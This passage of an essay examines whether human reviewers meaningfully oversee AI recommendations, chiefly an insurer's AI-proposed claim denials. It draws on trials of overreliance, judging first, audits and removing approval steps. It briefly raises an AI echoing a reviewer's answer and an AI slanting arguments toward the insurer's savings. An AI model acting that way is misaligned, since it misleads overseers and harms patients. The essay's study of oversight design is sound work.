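| Correct ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The thinking-first designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI did much better. Across all the meals, the new designs made almost no difference. Buçinca and colleagues also found no significant differences among the three designs, so the benefit can't be credited to answering first in particular. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chooses the approval screen its staff like best could therefore let more errors through.

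Results were less encouraging in a trial where 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026). Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% as the researchers cut the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 0%. In the last block, when the AI had failed completely, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Bihorac (2026) also reports, in *When you work with intelligent machines*, that judging first did not improve overall accuracy.

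It's unclear why judging first was associated with worse results in that block. The researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, which may have made first impressions unreliable, and with so few physicians the gap could be due to chance. Judging first can help only if the first judgment has some value, as it did in the meal experiment, where people without AI found the right ingredient in about half of the cases that the AI got wrong.

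An AI's influence can help when the AI is very good. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 physicians worked through written cases. They averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Both groups scored higher than physicians using conventional resources, who averaged 75%.

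Everett and colleagues also found that the physicians could influence the AI. They compared three diagnoses from each physician with the AI's list in 58 cases. When the AI had already seen the physician's answer, its list included all three in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had not. If a reviewer enters "deny" and then asks the AI for a second opinion, the AI might therefore just repeat the reviewer's answer. Bihorac, a physician, would have the doctor and the AI each record an impression before either sees the other's.

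Everett's physicians spent about a minute longer on each case when they judged first. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions, which raised it to 92 seconds. An extra 92 seconds would be more than a third of the reviewer's four minutes.

The trials don't show that reviewers reliably catch an AI's mistakes when they judge a case before seeing its recommendation. Judging first still helps with responsibility, because the reviewer has formed a judgment and can answer for it, whether or not the AI later agrees.

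### Leaving every option unselected

Removing the pre-ticked answer takes much less work, since it adds one click per claim. Experiments with donors, savers and people dividing money suggest that some reviewers would then deny fewer claims, although none of the participants were professionals reading files. An empty box may help a little with self-control, because the reviewer at least has to pick an answer, but it gives the reviewer no new power or facts.

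The benefit disappears if one answer creates more work than the other. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged an error put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. If "pay" opens a form with five questions and "deny" closes the claim, denial is still the easier answer even though both boxes start empty.

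An insurer could go further and show its reviewers only the AI's summary of the evidence, with no recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports interviews with clinicians about this choice for medical emergencies. Some found a risk level hard to interpret without advice. One said "medium risk" would leave them wondering, "is it recommended, or is it not?" Clinicians also wanted to be free to ignore recommendations they thought were wrong. Hiding the recommendation does not guarantee an open choice, because a reviewer who sees "72% likely to be unnecessary" may treat the number as a recommendation anyway.

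### The strongest case for each option

If the agent in the coin-flip trial had also made the best case for the other method, the 50 analysts would at least have known that a competent analyst could choose it. Similarly, the insurer's AI could write a short case for paying and a short case for denying, each with links to the relevant pages of the patient's file. This would mainly improve epistemic access.

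A one-sided explanation doesn't seem to help much. Bihorac describes a study led by Sarah Jabbour in which systematically biased AI predictions reduced the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Accuracy recovered little when the clinicians could also see which areas of the chest X-ray the AI had used.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested the effect of showing people the AI's top two answers. Among 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, people's accuracy rose 17.4 percentage points over the baseline on the 46 that the AI got right. On the 76 that it got wrong, accuracy rose 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People may have relied too much on the AI even when they could see a second answer.

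However, giving two answers is different from giving an argument for each, and on some questions both answers may have been wrong. A claims reviewer can only pay or deny, so one of the two arguments always supports the better decision. The result justifies testing the design on real claims, but it doesn't justify rejecting it.

The experiment also divided some questions into smaller tasks, which people did without seeing the AI's answers. This did not produce the same lopsided pattern. An insurer could similarly ask, "Does the doctor's letter say that physiotherapy failed?" before asking whether to pay for the scan.

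Arguments for both sides take longer to read, and they can make a weak case look stronger than it is. If the file plainly supports the scan, a fluent argument for denial could create unwarranted doubt. The AI should therefore be able to report that it found no good case for one of the options. Someone also has to check that the AI doesn't write better arguments for the answer that saves the insurer money.

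### A reason in the approver's own words

If a patient asks why the insurer refused a scan, the reviewer should have an answer. Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons prepares them to answer, and expecting to explain a decision can make people more attentive. But as the coin-flip trial showed, a fluent reason is weak evidence that the reviewer thought independently.

A question's timing and wording can make its answer harder to copy. Before seeing the recommendation, the reviewer could name the fact in the file that matters most. Afterwards, they could say what evidence would change their mind. Someone who has only skimmed the AI's summary will find these questions harder than "Why did you deny this claim?", although they could still ask another AI to answer them. An auditor can check a sample of the answers against the files.

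The insurer should ask for a reason whether the reviewer approves or rejects the recommendation. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after overriding a system may accept its output if they expect to have trouble explaining the override. Beck's experiment supports this concern. Requiring a report only for rejections, even to increase accountability, would worsen the reviewer's intentions.

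Writing for one minute about each of 120 claims would take two hours, a quarter of the working day, and reviewers would soon use a stock sentence for each kind of denial. Written reasons are more useful when reviewers have fewer decisions to explain.

### Fewer and larger approvals

Anthropic's testers refused the planted command less often late in a session, which is one reason to ask people for fewer approvals. A programmer could approve a plan for a piece of work and then let the agent run the routine commands it needs. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than commands, perhaps partly because programmers can usually understand a plan and have reason to care about it.

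Larger approvals can also include more actions that the programmer doesn't know about. Someone who approves "tidy up the project folder" hasn't knowingly approved deleting last year's accounts. It is fair to hold the programmer responsible for actions that the plan described or that they should have expected from it. Actions outside the plan need a new request, particularly if they are hard to reverse.

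The designer also needs a way to choose which cases reach a person. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the AI proposes a set of answers instead of one. The designer fixes a probability, such as 95%, that the set will contain the correct answer. If the set for a claim contains only "deny", the system acts alone. If it contains both "pay" and "deny", the claim goes to a reviewer. When there are more than two possible answers, the person chooses only from those in the set. This restriction has improved accuracy on some tasks.

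The 95% is an average over all claims. The system could do better than that on common scans and much worse on a rare disease, so the insurer would have to check the rare cases separately. What remains for the person to decide also matters. Faas and colleagues think designers can remove bad options without reducing a person's responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They argue that if the system leaves one sensible option and one absurd one, it would be unreasonable to hold the person responsible for the result.

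Reducing the number of approvals mainly protects self-control. Yan's experiment with permission rules suggests that it doesn't necessarily improve judgment. The time saved has to go into the remaining decisions.

### Recording refusals without punishing them

An insurer that never looks into cases where reviewers reject its AI's recommendations can't learn whether the AI or the reviewers are making the mistakes. But a record of these rejections can frighten the people who make them. In the interviews for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, clinicians worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with an AI, especially if the hospital kept the AI's recommendations in the patient's health record.

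Recording how often people follow an AI can push them in the opposite direction. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) had 220 people identify the objects in 50 blurred images. After giving their own answer, they saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time and could switch to it. At the end, everyone had to join a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on the accuracy of their answers.

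The only difference between the two groups was that Almog told one of them, half the participants, in advance that the researcher on the call would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. Their pay did not depend on the review. These participants followed the AI in about 39.5% of rounds, compared with 44% in the other group, and their final accuracy was 78.2% instead of 80.9%. Their first answers were no worse, so they lost accuracy by rejecting good advice.

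The pattern also appeared in paid work. For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025), the same economist hired 450 freelancers to categorise images and later offered some of them better-paid work. A personnel specialist who rated the workers saw either their accuracy alone or both their accuracy and how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers who knew the specialist could see their switches switched less often (26.2% versus 30.5%) and were less accurate (76.4% versus 79.1%).

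The workers' worry was reasonable. When Almog later asked some of them to rate one another, they marked people down slightly more for following three extra recommendations than for giving one wrong answer. They did this even though their own pay depended on picking accurate colleagues.

A reviewer may therefore reject good advice to look independent, or accept bad advice to stay out of trouble. Neither aim fits the job. An insurer could reduce both pressures by auditing a random sample of confirmations and refusals without showing the auditor the AI's recommendation. The auditor would then judge whether the file supported the decision, and couldn't penalise a reviewer for disagreeing with the AI. A reviewer should face no penalty for a refusal that was reasonable on the evidence but later turned out to be wrong.

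Money alone may not improve reviewers' intentions, and what a bonus rewards probably matters more than whether there is one. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect in Beck's experiment, but *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that a different incentive scheme significantly reduced overreliance among 180 people.

Neely proposes testing reviewers directly by planting known errors among the cases and measuring how many they catch. An insurer could add some clearly wrongful denials to the queue, making sure none reaches a patient. Unlike an approval log, the results would show how well the reviewers tell good proposals from bad ones. The insurer should use the results to assess working conditions before judging individuals. If nearly all the reviewers miss the planted errors, the insurer has probably given them a job that can't be done.

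### The reviewer's day

Suppose the insurer picks out the 20 most contested of the day's 120 claims and gives them 15 minutes each instead of four. That takes 300 of the reviewer's 480 minutes and leaves 180 for the other 100 claims, or 1.8 minutes each.

Fifteen minutes is enough to combine several of the designs. The reviewer could spend nine minutes reading the file and entering a provisional answer, four minutes on the AI's case for each option, and two minutes choosing an answer from two empty boxes and writing a reason. The reviewer could then meet all four conditions and fairly answer for the decision, including to the patient.

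For the other 100 claims, the reviewer still has the power to pay, but 1.8 minutes is too short to learn much from a file. Asking them to answer for these claims would be less fair than under the old schedule.

The insurer could instead take the 100 claims off the reviewer's list and decide them openly in its own name. The reviewer would spend the 180 minutes studying 12 of them, picked at random, for 15 minutes each. The reviewer would answer for the 32 claims they studied, and the insurer would answer for the other 88.

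An invented example shows what each schedule might achieve. Suppose the AI proposes to deny all 120 claims and nine of the denials are wrong. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 15% of wrong denials when spending 1.8 minutes on each claim, 40% when spending four minutes and 80% when spending 15. The 20 contested claims include six of the nine errors if the insurer sorts the claims well, but an average of only 1.5 if it sorts them no better than chance.

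| Schedule | Errors caught with good sorting | Errors caught with random sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Four minutes for every claim | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 15 minutes for 20 claims, 1.8 for 100 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 15 minutes for 20 claims and 12 sampled ones | 5.1 | 1.9 |

With good sorting, the second schedule catches 80% of six errors and 15% of three, or about 5.3 errors in total. It catches fewer than the original schedule if the sorting is random. On these figures, concentrating on contested claims is worthwhile only if they contain at least four of the nine errors.

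The insurer therefore makes one of the most important decisions of the day when it chooses which claims count as contested. If it relies on the AI's confidence, the AI's most confident mistakes will all be among the 100 less contested claims. Better signs of a contested claim might include a detailed objection from the patient's doctor, a missing document or a risk of serious harm from delay. The random sample then shows whether the sorting works. Over 20 working days, the reviewer would study 240 of the less contested claims. If 3% of those denials were wrong, the sample would contain about seven errors, and the reviewer would catch about six.

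If the insurer leaves the system unchanged after seeing those results, it does so knowing that about three patients a day receive a wrongful denial from the less contested group. It is then much more clearly responsible for the next wrongful denial than a reviewer who never saw the file.

Sampling doesn't help a patient whose file nobody picks. In places where only a clinician may deny care, such as California, the insurer couldn't send the 88 unreviewed denials. It could instead pay any claim that nobody has time to review. The insurer would then bear the cost of having too few reviewers, which gives it a reason to hire more. Studying all 120 claims for 15 minutes each would take 1,800 minutes, so the insurer would need nearly four reviewers instead of one. The disadvantages of paying unreviewed claims are that customers may pay more for insurance and some patients will have scans they don't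 need.

### Removing the approval step

Sometimes no practical design can make an approval meaningful, because the decisions come too fast or a person can't judge them. The deployer could then remove the approval step, tell the people affected that no human decided their case, and accept responsibility for the results.

One argument for doing this is that the person may add nothing. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in BMJ Digital Health & AI, notes that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform people who use the same systems. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of an article in the medical journal JAMA, warns that physician supervision may sometimes make results less accurate. In Everett's trial, the AI alone scored 87%, slightly above both groups of physicians who used it, though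 the difference was not significant. Written test cases are much tidier than real patients, but these results undermine the assumption that adding a person can only help.

Another argument is that signatures are misleading if reviewers can only approve denials without examining them. The signatures make it look as if somebody considered each case, and the reviewers may take the blame for mistakes they couldn't have found. Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require human oversight where the design reduces the overseer's responsibility and the overseer adds no meaningful benefit. Without the signature, a patient would know to complain to the insurer, and might also regain rights that EU law limits to solely automated decisions.

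The deployer is often better placed than an individual user to notice that an AI has gone wrong. Only 12.5% of the physicians in the heart-sound trial volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked. According to Neely, the researchers point to monitoring by organisations, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions. A hospital could notice that an AI had suddenly begun to call twice as many hearts healthy, even if no single doctor could.

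Some decisions require more than accuracy, however. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises an argument by the physicians Parsons and Rodman that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions even if AI becomes better at diagnosis. In their view, an AI cannot take over the responsibility to weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk and answer for the outcome. This is a strong argument for keeping a doctor who does those things, but it doesn't justify having a doctor sign a denial in 1.2 seconds.

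A weak check may also be better than none. Anthropic's testers stopped some of the dangerous commands. An annoying prompt might be worth keeping if it stops a command that would wipe a company's records. The deployer should therefore compare the approval step with what would replace it, such as an automatic check, a limit on what the agent can access, or a delay that lets people undo mistakes.

The argument that a review can't be real is also open to abuse. An insurer could give its reviewers four minutes per claim, show that they miss most errors, and then call them useless. Before it removes the review, it should have to show that reviewers still add little when they have enough time and can reject the AI's recommendation without penalty.

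Responsibility can also get lost inside an organisation, because a patient who hears that "the company" is responsible may find nobody to question. The insurer should name an executive who decides how the system is used, has the authority to stop it and must answer for its error rate. Patients also need to be able to appeal to a person who has enough time to read the file. The designer should answer for faults that the insurer could not reasonably have found. A written agreement between the insurer and the designer is useful because, without one, the insurer can blame the model and the designer can blame how the insurer used it.

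The case for removing the reviewer is strongest when the system approves payments, because a mistake costs the insurer money and the patient still gets the scan. It is weaker for denials. The insurer has causal power over its software and can learn far more about the error rate than any reviewer, but it saves money on every claim it refuses, so it may lack fitting intentions. Removing the reviewer doesn't remove that conflict of interest, so someone the insurer doesn't control would need to audit the denials.
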